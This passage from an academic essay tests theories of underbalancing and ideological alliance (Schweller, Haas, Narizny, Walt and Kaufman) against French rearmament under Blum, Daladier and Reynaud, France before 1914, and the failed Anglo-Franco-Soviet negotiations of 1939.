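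Schweller's distinction between willingness and ability fits this record well. Blum's governments were willing to arm, and the 1936 programme shows that a vulnerable government can adopt an ambitious policy. But only 550 million of the programme's 14 billion francs, less than 4 per cent, were available for immediate spending. The rest depended on governments keeping the confidence of lenders, which Blum could not do, partly because of who his voters were.

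### Daladier, Reynaud and the general strike

Daladier became premier in April 1938 and stayed for almost two years. Parliament let him legislate by decree, and in November he made Reynaud finance minister. Reynaud issued thirty-two decree-laws within two weeks. Time reported that he told the country France needed to raise industrial production by 30 to 40 per cent, but putting every unemployed person back to work would raise it by only 7 per cent. The rest would have to come from longer hours and new investment. The decrees ended the forty-hour week in practice, cut public works and raised taxes, including a 2 per cent levy that reached the lowest-paid workers. The Spectator's *M. Reynaud's Plan* (1938) remarked that the sacrifices fell much more heavily on workers than on other classes.

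The unions responded by calling four million workers out on a one-day strike on 30 November. The government requisitioned the railways and other public services and threatened strikers with prosecution. The left was already split over Munich, and most public services kept running. Employers afterwards dismissed or locked out thousands of strikers. The strike's failure persuaded investors that the government would not give way.

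Their money came back quickly. By Reynaud's own figures, printed in the Otago Daily Times' *French Finance* (1939), the fund that France used to steady the franc grew from 2.1 billion francs at the end of October to 12.5 billion at the end of December. Relief that Munich had avoided war probably played some part. But the agreement was already a month old at the end of October, and the large increase came only after the decrees and the strike.

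Arms spending and output rose too. The 1939 budget added £160 million for armaments, according to *Sensational Reports*, a news dispatch from Paris. In March 1939, after the Germans occupied Prague, France adopted a further programme of nearly 65 billion francs. In April, Reynaud announced that industrial production had risen 12 per cent since November. By then, armaments workers could legally work sixty hours a week.

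Aircraft production gives the clearest test of whether output followed authority. Porch gives the following figures.

| | 1938 | 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| French aircraft built per month | 40 | 300 (at the outbreak of war) |
| Workers in the French aircraft industry | 35,000 | 180,000 (December) |
| Aircraft in the French air force | 533 | 2,227 (September) |

Output rose more than sevenfold while the workforce grew about fivefold. Schweller's theory predicts such a rise, but Daladier's authority was probably not the main cause of its timing. Production had almost stopped in 1937 because Blum's government was nationalising the aircraft firms and moving factories out of German bombing range, and because France had few modern designs to build. The air ministry's recovery plan dates from March 1938, before Daladier became premier, and the factories could not be re-equipped until January 1939. Output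 would have risen in 1939 even under a weaker government, though perhaps by less, because the new plants needed the money and long shifts that Reynaud's policy supplied.

A secure government has more room to act, but it can still plan badly, as Daladier's did. By 1 April 1939 the air force had received only 433 of the first 1,878 aircraft in the plan. Daladier considered creating an armaments ministry in 1938 and had the decree powers to do it, but he put it off until the war began. Porch criticises him for setting production quotas without securing the coal, metals and transport to meet them.

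French society remained divided. Daladier's government grew stronger by defeating the unions, not by settling the quarrel between classes. *Intervention étatique et réarmement en France 1935-1939* (Frankenstein, 1980) argues that the state let employers recover profits and control in 1938–39 in return for their cooperation in defence. In July 1939 Daladier also extended the life of the Chamber by two years, to June 1942. The excuse, according to *Time*, was that an election campaign would advertise French divisions. In Schweller's terms, government vulnerability fell while social cohesion stayed low, and arms production still rose.

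This suggests that government vulnerability mattered more than social cohesion, at least in the short run. A comparison with Germany supports this. *La politique française de réarmement de 1936 à 1940* (Garraud 2005) argues that clashes of class interest held back French rearmament, but that much the same was true of Germany. If so, class conflict cannot by itself explain why Germany was ahead. Hitler had abolished free trade unions in May 1933, so German workers had far fewer ways to press their grievances on the government. Germany had also started rearming two years earlier, which would have given it a lead under almost any French government.

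### France before 1914

Schweller describes France from 1877 to 1898 as too divided to balance effectively against Germany. Royalists opposed republicans, Catholics opposed anticlericals, and supporters of colonial expansion opposed those who wanted to concentrate on Europe. Republicans hesitated to spend more on an army whose officers were often royalist and Catholic, because a stronger army might help the old elites return to power. In his account, the royalists and the Church lost influence after 1898, enthusiasm for colonies declined, and the economy grew fast. Governments could then raise more money for defence without fearing for the republic.

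Cabinet stability fits this division only loosely. The table counts a premier's consecutive cabinets as one premiership.

| Period | Premierships | Average length (months) | Schweller's coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1877 to June 1898 | 25 | 10 | Divided |
| June 1898 to December 1913 | 13 | 14 | More cohesive |
| January 1933 to April 1938 | 12 | 5 | Divided |
| April 1938 to March 1940 | 1 | 23 | Divided |

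Governments lasted longer after 1898, mainly because Pierre Waldeck-Rousseau, Émile Combes and Clemenceau each held office for more than two and a half years. But from March 1911 to December 1913, when France was preparing hardest for war, five premiers averaged under seven months in office, not much longer than premiers lasted before Daladier.

The Franco-Russian alliance is the biggest difficulty for Schweller's account. It was France's most important act of external balancing before 1914, and France concluded it while supposedly divided. The two governments exchanged letters in August 1891, their generals signed a draft military convention a year later, and both governments had ratified it by January 1894. Russia promised to fight Germany with 700,000 to 800,000 men if Germany attacked France, and France promised 1.3 million if Germany attacked Russia. In these years France went through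 five premiers and a huge corruption scandal over the Panama Canal, and an anarchist threw a bomb into the Chamber of Deputies a few weeks before the ratification.

France was able to form the alliance despite its divisions for several reasons. The constitution let the president ratify such a treaty without showing it to parliament, so the factions never had to vote on it. Charles de Freycinet at the war ministry and Alexandre Ribot at the foreign ministry both kept their posts from 1890 to January 1893, even when the premier changed. The alliance also needed almost no taxes. French savers had been buying Russian bonds since 1888, and their loans tied the two countries together at no direct cost to the budget.

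Schweller could reply that domestic weakness mainly limits a state's ability to raise money and men, and a secret treaty requires neither. This is a fair defence of the general theory, and it fits the imaginary Velmark government, which signs an alliance because it cannot pass a tax. It supports the claim that France underbalanced until 1898 less well. A simpler explanation for the delay before 1891 is that Russia was not available. Bismarck had tied Russia to Germany through treaties, and the tsar had little reason to accept a republic as an ally until Bismarck's successor let the last of them lapse in 1890. France then took about four years to complete the alliance.

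Germany also probably did not meet Schweller's definition of a dangerous and unappeasable aggressor before 1890. Bismarck wanted to keep France isolated, and there were war scares in 1875 and 1887, but Germany was not seeking to conquer its neighbours. France still armed seriously. It built a chain of forts along the new frontier after 1874, and a law of 1889 required most young men, including trainee priests, to serve in the army, normally for three years. A more united France might have done more, but the shortfall was modest compared with that of the 1930s.

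The years after 1898 were also less harmonious than Schweller's division suggests. The Dreyfus affair, the quarrel over a Jewish officer whom the army had wrongly convicted of treason, was at its height in 1898 and 1899. In February 1899 the nationalist Paul Déroulède tried to lead soldiers in a coup. In 1904 a scandal broke over the war minister, Louis André, who had been using reports from Masonic lodges on officers' religion to decide promotions. Parliament separated Church and state only in December 1905, and the courts did not clear Dreyfus until 1906. On 21 March 1905 France cut military service from three years to two. Ten days later the German emperor landed at Tangier and challenged French plans for Morocco.

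France balanced well abroad in these years. Théophile Delcassé, foreign minister from 1898 to 1905 under five premiers, strengthened the Russian alliance and reached the 1904 agreement with Britain. As in the early 1890s, a long-serving minister and a fairly secretive foreign ministry kept policy steady while politicians fought about religion and the army. The agreement with Britain rested on a colonial bargain in which France accepted British control of Egypt in return for a free hand in Morocco, so the appetite for colonies had not faded as much as Schweller's account requires.

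Internal balancing came later, in 1913, when Germany enlarged its army by more than 100,000 men and the French government proposed to restore three-year service. Socialists and many Radicals fought the bill, and some soldiers mutinied when they learned they would have to stay on. The Chamber passed it in July by 358 votes to 204. Louis Barthou, the premier who got it through, lost office in December in a dispute over the loan meant to pay for it. The left made gains in the 1914 election, partly by opposing the law, but the new premier, René Viviani, left it in force.

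Schweller is right that the republic of 1913 could ask for more than the republic of 1880, since ministers no longer had to fear a royalist restoration. But its elites had a majority large enough to pass one costly law when faced with an obvious German challenge, rather than a stable consensus. The resources the state could extract were still considerably limited. The Senate blocked a general income tax until July 1914, so France relied on borrowing and older taxes throughout the cohesive period. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, puts French government debt in 1913 at more than 33 billion francs, much of it from preparing for war or paying for past defeat.

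The French army's war plans also complicate Schweller's account. France after 1898 is the only main case in his book that balances fairly prudently, yet its army went to war in 1914 with an offensive doctrine. In August 1914 French troops attacked into Lorraine and the Ardennes while the main German force advanced through Belgium, and about 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August alone. Schweller's definition of underbalancing includes balancing inefficiently, and it is hard to call a strategy efficient when it lost so much of the army in the first month, though one could answer that his theory is about how much effort a state makes and not how its generals use the result. The offensive did have one diplomatic purpose, since France had promised to attack Germany at the same time as Russia so that neither would face the whole German army alone.

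### What the French comparison holds constant

In all three periods, France had the same constitution, the same powerful neighbour and a Chamber that could easily dismiss a government. None of these alone can therefore explain why French behaviour differed between periods. In particular, a weak parliamentary system did not always produce weak balancing.

Much else changed over these years. Russia was a willing ally in 1914, but the Soviet Union was a distrusted partner in 1936. Germany had about 65 million people to France's 39 million in 1911, a gap that had grown from only about 5 million in 1871. The First World War had killed some 1.3 million French soldiers, and few families wanted another war. Before 1914 the franc was secure and French savers lent heavily abroad, but by 1936 the same class was moving its money out of the country. French commanders went from an excessive faith in attack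 to an equally strong faith in defence. Any of these changes could explain why France did better against Germany before 1914, and Schweller's comparison cannot separate their effects from those of elite division.

The period from 1937 to 1939 is more useful because France kept the same Chamber, elected in 1936, the same war minister, Daladier, and the same army commander, Gamelin. Chautemps and Bonnet cut arms spending in 1937 because they feared for the franc. Two years later, Daladier and Reynaud were spending far more on arms, and the franc was stronger. Germany had become much more threatening, which helps explain why parliament voted for larger programmes but not why lenders came back to a country in more danger than before. The lenders more likely returned because the government had defeated the unions.

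## Fear of communism and economic interests as obstacles to a Soviet alliance

By the summer of 1939 France had money, a secure government and armaments workers on sixty-hour weeks, but it still lacked a large allied army east of Germany, such as Russia had provided in 1914. Only the Soviet Union could supply one, and Britain and France negotiated with Moscow from April to August without securing an alliance. Their difficulty raising money for arms explains little about this failure, since a treaty, like the Franco-Russian one of the 1890s, requires little tax revenue. Several scholars have therefore looked for the obstacle in British and French leaders' views of communism, or in what those leaders' supporters stood to lose.

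### Haas's theory of alliances between enemies

The political scientist Mark Haas argued in a 2003 article that ideology kept Britain and France from allying with the Soviet Union. In *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?* (2021), he turned the argument into a general theory about states that dislike each other's political systems but face the same military threat. His book *Frenemies* followed in 2022.

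The theory starts from ideological distance, the gap between two governments' principles for ordering domestic politics. Leaders tend to distrust governments with very different principles and to expect their interests to clash. A British Conservative who thought Moscow wanted to abolish private property everywhere would suspect that a Soviet offer of help served that aim, but would not suspect this of the same offer from Belgium.

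Leaders also fear that an alliance will spread the partner's ideas at home. A government that has signed a treaty with Moscow will find it harder to tell voters that the local communists serve a hostile power. If the communists gain from this, the leaders may lose office, or the political system may change.

A shared military threat still pushes the two states together, and Haas finds that each force has prevailed at critical times. Two variables help determine which force prevails. The first is regime vulnerability, or how susceptible a state is to major ideological change at home. This differs from Schweller's government vulnerability, because cabinets can fall every few months in a country where nobody expects a revolution, and a cabinet with a huge majority can still fear one. The second is the pattern of ideological distances among the threatened state, its possible ally and the aggressor.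 In *Враг моего врага* ("My Enemy's Enemy"), a review of Haas's book, Eryashev and Makarycheva (2022) describe the patterns in the table.

| Pattern of ideological distances | Expected policy of the threatened state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressor closer than the possible ally | Side with the aggressor | Italy, which opposed Germany over Austria in 1934 but was working with it by 1936 |
| Aggressor and possible ally equally distant | Divide, delay and send mixed signals | Britain in the 1930s |
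| Aggressor and possible ally very far from each other | Pass the buck | Britain and France in the 1930s |
| Possible ally closer than the aggressor | Ally | Saudi Arabia and the United States in the Cold War |
| Aggressor and possible ally close to each other | Court the possible ally to keep the two apart | France and Russia before 1914 |

Britain appears in two rows, and one could argue for a third. Some British leaders remarked that the Nazis, unlike the communists, did not reject capitalism. Suppose a minister scores each country's ideological distance from Britain out of 10, giving Germany 3 and the Soviet Union 9 on property, and both 9 on political freedom. If the minister weights the two issues equally, Germany averages 6 and the Soviet Union 9, so the theory suggests siding with Germany. If the minister cares only about political freedom, both score 9 and the theory predicts division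 and delay. A scholar who already knows what Britain did could choose weights that fit the outcome. Eryashev and Makarycheva note that measuring ideology remains a problem for the theory, although they think the theory can be refuted. A state that joined an ideological enemy against an ideologically similar aggressor would be evidence against it.

Haas also argues that states are more likely to underbalance when the great powers promote more than two rival ideologies. In the 1930s there were three, and a liberal democracy that feared fascism could not simply ally with every state that opposed fascism.

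### The French right before and after the Popular Front

France offers the best test of regime vulnerability because French communism grew quickly in the mid-1930s while Germany was becoming more dangerous. If military threat alone drove policy, the French right should have become keener on a Soviet alliance, but Haas's theory predicts that it would become less keen.

French parliamentary support for ties with the Soviet Union fell between 1933 and 1936. In May 1933 the Chamber of Deputies approved a non-aggression pact by 554 votes to 1. Louis Barthou, a conservative foreign minister, worked for closer ties in 1934, and Pierre Laval signed a mutual assistance pact in May 1935. The Chamber approved that pact in February 1936 by 353 votes to 164, with most of the opposition coming from the right. By then the Communists belonged to the Popular Front. They had won about ten seats in 1932 and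 won seventy-two in the spring of 1936.

The 1933 and 1936 votes are not strictly comparable, since promising to help in a war is a greater commitment than promising not to attack. Some deputies also warned, correctly, that Hitler would use the 1936 pact as an excuse to enter the Rhineland. But the timing rules out two other explanations for the difference between the votes. Stalin's purge of the army began in earnest in 1937, after the February 1936 vote. French savers lost their money when the Bolsheviks repudiated Russia's debts in 1918, well before either vote.

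French conservatives had shown no such fear of the tsar. His autocracy was about as far from the republic's principles as a European government could be, but no sizeable French movement took inspiration from it. According to Eryashev and Makarycheva, the right and centre used the Russian alliance against the socialists before 1914. They told voters that France needed the alliance in such dangerous times and so could not risk a government of the left. After 1917, an alliance with Russia helped the left instead.

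By 1939 the danger of revolution in France had receded, since the general strike of November 1938 had failed and the Popular Front had broken up. Haas's theory suggests that a Soviet alliance should then have become easier to accept, and to some extent it did. Hucker's *Public Opinion, the Press, and the Failed Anglo-Franco-Soviet Negotiations of 1939* shows that Daladier was willing to risk offending the right, on whose votes he depended, because he thought an alliance was strategically valuable and that most of the public wanted it. The conservative deputy Henri de Kérillis argued that France could keep its existing promises only with Soviet help. Others remained opposed, including the journalist Léon Bailby, who accused Moscow of using "corruption and blackmail" to revive the Popular Front. But Germany had also just occupied Prague, so military danger and the lower risk of revolution both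 favoured an alliance in 1939, and their effects in France cannot be separated as they can for 1936.

### What British leaders feared

Britain fits this half of the theory less well. The Communist Party of Great Britain had one member of parliament, and Hucker calls the internal communist threat negligible. If regime vulnerability were decisive, Britain should have found a Soviet alliance easier to accept than France did, but in 1939 France pressed for one while Britain held back.

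One explanation is that British leaders feared communism abroad more than at home. Haslam (2021) summarises this argument from his archival history *The Spectre of War* in the British Academy lecture series *10-Minute Talks*. He begins with Britain's failed attempt to crush the Bolsheviks in 1918 and 1919. Between 1925 and 1927, the Communist International, which Moscow had founded to spread revolution, helped lead a nationalist movement in China that nearly destroyed British trade and investment there. Many of the ministers who had lived through this were back in government in the mid-1930s.

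In Haslam's account, these ministers disliked the fascist states but thought them the lesser danger. They feared that communists might take over Germany if Hitler's regime collapsed. The factory occupations in France in the summer of 1936 and the revolution inside republican Spain seemed to show that communism was advancing again in western Europe. By 1938 the ministers believed they had to either let the Soviet Union into central Europe to help stop Hitler or let Germany have Czechoslovakia, and they chose the latter.

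Haslam's account explains why a government that feared no revolution at home would still be wary of a Soviet alliance. It also partly corrects the common picture of Soviet policy in these years as purely defensive. *How Fear of Communism Led to the Rise of Hitler and Nazism*, The Wire's review of the book, points out that Stalin put building socialism in one country above everything else but kept the International going. From 1935 the International told communists to cooperate with socialists and liberals against fascism. A British minister could see this as reassuring or as a cleverer way to gain power, and the events of 1936 encouraged the second view.

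The argument is weakest on how much the fear of communism mattered relative to other fears. British ministers in 1938 also dreaded bombing, doubted that France would attack, and had almost no army to send. Haslam extends the argument to Czechoslovakia and Poland, saying that both feared Bolshevism more than the Germans. This seems too strong for Czechoslovakia, which signed its own assistance pact with Moscow in May 1935. The pact bound the Soviet Union to act only if France did so first, but a government that feared Soviet help above all would hardly have signed it.

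### The talks of 1939

After Prague the British government had to treat a Soviet alliance as a real option. On 17 April the Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, proposed a full alliance with Britain and France, under which each would help the others and the states between the Baltic and the Black Sea. Britain took three weeks to answer and did not accept. By then Stalin had replaced Litvinov with Vyacheslav Molotov.

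Chamberlain wrote to one of his sisters on 26 March that he felt "the most profound distrust of Russia." He doubted both that the Soviet Union could mount an effective offensive and that its motives had much to do with liberty. The letter contains both military and ideological objections, and it does not show which came first. Hucker adds that Chamberlain had not given up on appeasing Germany or Italy and feared that a Soviet pact would end any chance of doing so.

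Much of the Conservative press disagreed with him. The Sunday Times thought it would be "the height of folly" to refuse Russian help out of dislike for Soviet domestic policy. The Daily Telegraph wrote that an overwhelming mass of British opinion would approve of a pact. The Daily Mail was more reluctant because it worried that an alliance would drive Italy, Spain and Japan towards Germany. Hucker contrasts French opponents of the alliance, who mostly worried about its effects on French politics, with British opponents, who worried about its effects on other governments. This is roughly what one would expect if the French regime was more vulnerable, even though France was keener to sign.

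Opinion polls, like the press, showed support for an alliance. In June, 84 per cent of respondents to a British Gallup poll favoured a military alliance with France and Russia. Politicians mostly distrusted polls and relied on newspapers. Chamberlain's majority let him ignore Labour and Liberal papers, but not Conservative ones. He told colleagues on 20 May that he would rather resign than sign an alliance with the Soviets, according to the diary of Alexander Cadogan, the head of the Foreign Office. Four days later the cabinet agreed to offer one. Chamberlain then had the offer tied to an article of the League of Nations covenant, and noted with satisfaction that the League might one day amend the article, which would make the commitment temporary.

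Hucker concludes that public pressure nearly produced an alliance and then helped to prevent it. Soviet leaders, who read the western newspapers, decided that London and Paris would have to give way and raised their demands. From mid-June the press turned against them. The historian P. M. H. Bell, by contrast, thought the talks had no chance, because Moscow demanded a sphere of influence in eastern Europe that the west, and Britain in particular, would not grant. On either view, British anti-communism was only part of the cause. But the British government was mostly responsible for the weeks lost in April and May, when western opinion was most willing to make large concessions.

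### Churchill, Vansittart and other anti-communists

Some anti-communists supported the alliance. As war secretary in 1919, Churchill had pressed for intervention against the Bolsheviks. Twenty years later he asked the Commons why Britain, if it would accept an alliance with Russia once war began, should shrink from one in peacetime, when it might prevent the war. Robert Vansittart, who had predicted that France would need more help than Chamberlain planned to give, was a firm anti-communist but wanted Soviet help. So did many of the Conservative rebels around Anthony Eden, known as the "Glamour Boys."

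When civil war broke out in Spain in 1936, Churchill's sympathies leaned towards Franco's side, but by 1938 he thought a Franco victory would endanger Britain. His opinion of communism was much the same, but he had come to think Germany so dangerous that communism mattered less.

Haas's theory can account for the quarrel between Churchill and Chamberlain, since it expects elites to divide when the aggressor and the possible ally are about equally distant ideologically. But it does not explain why each man took the side he did, since both were Conservatives attached to private property and the empire. Their positions seem to have depended on how soon each expected Hitler to attack Britain's vital interests and whether he trusted Hitler to honour an agreement.

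### The Red Army and the Polish frontier

Structural realists explain the missing alliance more simply, arguing that the Soviet Union was a poor ally in 1938 and 1939, whatever its ideology. Stalin had purged the Red Army, killing three of its five marshals and dismissing or arresting tens of thousands of officers. Hucker reports that western governments believed the purges had destroyed the army's ability to intervene for Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union also had no border with Germany, so its troops would have had to cross Poland or Romania, and both refused.

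Poland and Romania had reasons besides ideology to keep Soviet troops out. Russia had ruled much of Poland for more than a century, and a war between the two countries in 1920 had left Poland with land the Soviets wanted back. Romania held Bessarabia, which Moscow also claimed. Neither government believed that a Soviet army would leave once it had arrived. When the Soviet defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, asked the British and French military missions on 14 August 1939 whether his troops could pass through Poland and Romania, the missions had no answer. Nine days later the Soviet Union signed its pact with Germany.

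Haas replies by comparing people who faced the same facts. British Conservatives, Liberals and Labour politicians and the French parties all knew about the purges and the geography, yet they disagreed about an alliance, largely along ideological lines. If estimates of Soviet strength had driven policy, attitudes should have followed those estimates, but conservatives in both countries were suspicious before the purges began. On this view, low opinions of the Red Army resulted partly from dislike of the Soviet state.

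Some British behaviour supports this. On 31 March 1939 Britain guaranteed Poland, whose army was much smaller than the Soviet Union's and whose industry could not have sustained a long war. Hucker cites the historian Geoffrey Hicks, who calls the guarantee "the very antithesis" of Churchill's grand alliance and notes that it spared many Conservatives an alignment with Moscow. A government choosing allies strictly by their military worth would at least have reached an agreement with the Soviet Union first. In mid-May the British chiefs of staff came to support a full alliance, mainly because they feared what would happen if the Soviet Union joined Germany. After that, Chamberlain was resisting the alliance against the advice of his own military advisers.

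The military doubts were still reasonable. The Red Army lost more than 120,000 dead against much smaller Finland in the winter of 1939–40. But it had also routed a Japanese army in Mongolia in August 1939. Observers at the time could fairly have judged it clumsy but very large, and even a clumsy army might have forced Germany to keep dozens of divisions in the east. The refusal to let Soviet troops through is the stronger part of the realist argument. A change of attitude in London could not have moved the Polish government quickly, although a British government that wanted the alliance more could have made its guarantee conditional on Polish cooperation.

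### The alliance of 1941 and the delayed Chinese alignment

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and Churchill, by then prime minister, promised the Soviets help in a broadcast the same evening. Britain and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on 12 July and a twenty-year treaty in May 1942. The Soviet system had not changed, and the ideological distance between the two countries had if anything grown, because the Soviet Union had invaded Poland, Finland and the Baltic states since 1939.

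Britain's practical position was now completely different. France had fallen, Britain had no other great power fighting beside it, and it could no longer pass the buck to anyone. The Soviet army was already fighting the Germans, so Britain did not need Polish permission for anything. British leaders still feared Soviet influence, and the BBC did not play the Internationale, then the Soviet anthem, alongside the other allies' anthems until January 1942. The fear had some basis, since membership of the British Communist Party rose from under 20,000 before the war to about 56,000 in 1942. The government accepted this risk because defeat by Germany would have been far worse.

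So ideology seems to delay alliances between ideological rivals more than it forbids them, which fits Haas's framework because it does not treat ideology as an absolute barrier. But the framework does not say how severe a threat must be to overcome a given ideological distance. The German occupation of Prague was not quite enough to bring Britain into a Soviet alliance in 1939, but the fall of France was more than enough two years later.

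Haas uses the alignment of China and the United States against the Soviet Union as an example of delay that did not end in catastrophe. Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in March 1969, and President Richard Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, but the two governments did not establish full diplomatic relations until 1 January 1979. Realists would expect two states that feared the same power to align faster.

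Haas's variables suggest why China might have held back. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong and his radical followers were fighting what they saw as capitalist tendencies inside the Communist Party, and friendlier relations with the United States, the leading capitalist power, could help their rivals. Mao died in September 1976, and his successors arrested the leading radicals a month later. By the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping was opening the economy to foreign trade, so ties with the United States now served the leadership's programme.

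Other things changed as well. Washington agreed only in December 1978 to end its defence treaty with Taiwan, as Beijing wanted. Watergate had brought down Nixon before he could complete his China policy. The Soviet threat also looked worse after Moscow signed a treaty with Vietnam in November 1978. Much of the delay therefore came from the American side, and had more to do with Taiwan than with fear that Chinese communism would spread to the United States. The case supports Haas's explanation of Chinese behaviour more than of American behaviour. China and the Soviet Union also became enemies despite sharing an official ideology, which is a further difficulty for his argument. Governments with the same doctrine can threaten each other by competing to define it, and a simple measure of ideological distance does not capture this.

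### Narizny's objections and the argument from markets

Narizny's *The Political Economy of Alignment* (2003), which traces British alignments from 1905 to 1939, argues that British parties' views on a Soviet alliance did not match their distance from communism, as they should have if ideology had been decisive. The Labour leadership favoured working with Moscow but was hostile to communists at home. It repeatedly refused to let the Communist Party affiliate, and in January 1939 it expelled Stafford Cripps for campaigning for a British popular front. The Liberals, who believed in private property and free trade, also favoured cooperation.

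Before 1914 the parties' positions were reversed. Conservatives supported alignment with France and Russia against Germany more firmly than Liberals, many of whom wanted better relations with Berlin. In August 1914 the Conservative leaders promised to back the Liberal government if it stood by France and Russia, while much of the cabinet was still hesitating.

Haas has a fair answer to some of this. Labour could detest British communists and still find fascism, which had crushed trade unions in Germany, further from its own principles. An ideological theory also predicts Liberal distaste for the tsar's autocracy before 1914. But France was a republic with an elected parliament, so by the same logic Liberals should have found it more congenial than Conservatives did. The Liberals of the 1930s are even harder for Haas to explain, because their views on property were about as far from Moscow's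 as the Conservatives' were.

Narizny's own explanation is economic. Parties draw votes and money from particular sectors, which depend on markets and investments in particular regions. A party therefore tends to favour alignments that protect its supporters' business abroad, and policy changes when a different coalition takes office. Coal shows how this could work. Mining districts mostly voted Labour by the 1930s and sold much of their export coal in Europe, so they stood to lose if Germany extended its trade controls across the continent. A firm that sold mainly to India or Australia had less at stake in eastern Europe and more to fear from a war that would endanger the empire. The government had given preference to imperial trade since 1932, and by 1938 the empire took about half of British exports. Before 1914, Germany had been Britain's largest European customer, and free-trading Liberal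 exporters had good reason to want peace with it.

The sectoral theory is attractive because it covers both periods with one mechanism, which the simple ideological account does not. It has more trouble explaining individuals' positions and rapid changes of opinion. Churchill was probably the most devoted imperialist in British politics and had fought his own party over self-government for India, yet he led the call for a grand alliance. Conservative newspapers swung towards a Soviet pact within weeks of the occupation of Prague, too quickly for changes in British export markets to be the cause. Sectoral interests may explain a party's initial position, but the shift in the spring of 1939 was a response to Germany.

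### Class and the cost of rearmament

A second article, *Both Guns and Butter, or Neither* (Narizny 2003), looks at who pays for arms. A major rearmament programme usually requires more progressive taxes and more government interference in the economy. Both hurt the upper classes most, and their effects on the balance between classes may outlast the danger. When threats rise sharply, conservative governments should therefore be more likely than left-wing ones to use alliances and appeasement as substitutes for arms.

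Blum's arms programme of September 1936 and the revolt of Conservative businessmen against Chamberlain's profits levy in 1937 both fit this explanation well. Daladier and Reynaud fit it less well, because they relied on the right and armed faster than Blum had. But they did so by lengthening hours and taxing low-paid workers, which suggests that conservatives object more to paying for rearmament than to rearmament itself. Marzian and Trebesch, in *Guns and Butter*, studied 114 military spending booms in twenty countries between 1870 and 2022. Governments paid for wartime booms mainly by borrowing, but for peacetime booms with a more even mix of debt and taxes. This supports the premise that rearming in peacetime raises taxes, but it doesn't show which class paid them.

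If conservatives look for allies to avoid paying for arms, Chamberlain should have been eager for Soviet help, since the Red Army had more than a hundred divisions that British taxpayers would not have had to fund. Something else must have made this cheap substitute unacceptable, and hostility to communism is the obvious candidate. The class argument and Haas's theory therefore explain more together than either does alone. The cost of arms made conservatives want an alternative, and they turned to appeasement because their dislike of Moscow ruled out the best one.

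*The international political economy of appeasement* (Anievas, 2010) goes further and treats anti-communism as a product of class. This Marxist account explains British policy by the structure of British capitalism, in particular the close relations between the City of London, the Bank of England and the Treasury. It draws on historians' studies of the City's business with Germany. When Germany's banks nearly collapsed in 1931, foreign creditors agreed to leave their short-term loans in place. London merchant banks still had tens of millions of pounds tied up under these "standstill" agreements, and a war would have wiped the loans out. Some British officials also hoped that trade and credit would strengthen supposed moderates in Berlin.

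Anievas also explains why Britain and Germany clashed. Germany industrialised later and under different conditions, so its ruling classes sought security through expansion, while Britain's already had an empire to defend. Structural realists label Germany dissatisfied and Britain satisfied, but Anievas tries to explain how they became so.

Anievas treats Churchill and Vansittart as exceptions. He argues that the link between class and fear of the Soviet Union is a general tendency, which a few anti-communists who thought the Nazis more dangerous do not refute. That is reasonable in principle, but by May 1939 Eden's group and much of the Conservative press also favoured a Soviet alliance, and they belonged to the same class as the people they opposed. By then there were enough exceptions to need their own explanation.

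### Telling ideology from interest

Ideology and interest are hard to separate in Britain because the people who most feared communism often had the most to lose from high taxes or a war with Germany. Comparing whole parties cannot settle the matter, but comparing Conservative members of parliament with one another would help. If Narizny is right, those who wanted a Soviet alliance should have come disproportionately from districts that exported to Europe. If Haas is right, they should have resembled their colleagues economically but differed in how dangerous they thought communism was. Anievas's account could be tested by comparing bankers who had loans frozen in Germany with bankers who did not.

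The British government signed a trade agreement with the Soviet Union in 1934 and in 1936 guaranteed £10 million of credit for Soviet purchases in Britain. Conservative ministers were thus willing to trade with a communist state well before they would consider fighting alongside it. If commercial interests had dictated alignment, the growing trade should have made the government more open to a pact, but there is little sign that it did.

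France between 1933 and 1936 is the closest case to a natural experiment, because the strength of the Communists changed much more in those years than trade or the class structure did. The right's change of mind about a Soviet alliance therefore seems to have come more from fear of revolution than from a wish to defend markets. A sceptic could answer that the two motives are the same, because a communist government would have seized the property of the people who feared it. Separating them would require a case in which leaders feared a foreign ideology that did not threaten their wealth.

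The modern Middle East may offer such a case. *Ideologies, Alignments, and Underbalancing in the New Middle East Cold War* (2017) argues that Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Turkey did not combine against Iran mainly because they had conflicting ideas about the role of Islam in politics and their rulers feared what those differences could do to them at home. None of the three wanted to abolish private property, so class interest in the 1930s sense can hardly explain why they kept apart.

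## Whether democracies balance more slowly and whether threats unite them

Saudi Arabia failed to form a common front against Iran even though it has no electorate to hold it back. Yet explanations of the 1930s often blame democracy for the late response to Germany. This can mean that democracies balance later than other states, or that divided states do, whatever their constitution. People who worry about either often hope that a serious enough threat will unite the country. These are three separate claims, and a country's record can support one while contradicting another.

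### Democracies and dictatorships facing Hitler

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), the political scientist Stephen Walt argued that states balance against the most threatening state, not simply the strongest, and that they do this far more often than they bandwagon. In his theory, a state's threat depends on its total power, its distance, its ability to attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. Robert Kaufman disputed Walt's account in "To Balance or to Bandwagon?" (*Security Studies*, 1992), arguing that European states in the 1930s balanced late, inefficiently or not at all, and that the democracies were especially slow. Democracies might be slower because an elected government needs consent to raise taxes or conscript soldiers, and voters who remember one war want to believe a foreign leader who promises not to start another.

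Walt replied in the same issue that the 1930s fit his theory better than Kaufman allowed, because Hitler's intentions were unclear at first and resistance grew as they became clearer. Walt is right that balancing late differs from bandwagoning, but his reply does not explain why some states took so much longer than others. It also runs the risk Rose saw in arguments from perception, since a scholar can explain almost any delay by saying that leaders had not yet recognised the threat.

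Testing Kaufman's claim about democracies requires comparing them with dictatorships that faced Germany in the same years. Among the four states compared here, democracy is a poor guide to which resisted early. Poland, under authoritarian rule since a coup in 1926, signed a non-aggression pact with Hitler in 1934 and annexed part of Czechoslovakia in October 1938, eleven months before Germany invaded Poland. Stalin chose to stay out of the war in 1939. Mussolini sent troops to the Austrian border to deter Hitler in 1934 but was his ally by 1939. Czechoslovakia, a parliamentary democracy, allied with both France and the Soviet Union, began fortifying its border in 1935 and mobilised more than a million men in September 1938. Its position next to Germany explains much of this effort, but Poland also bordered Germany.

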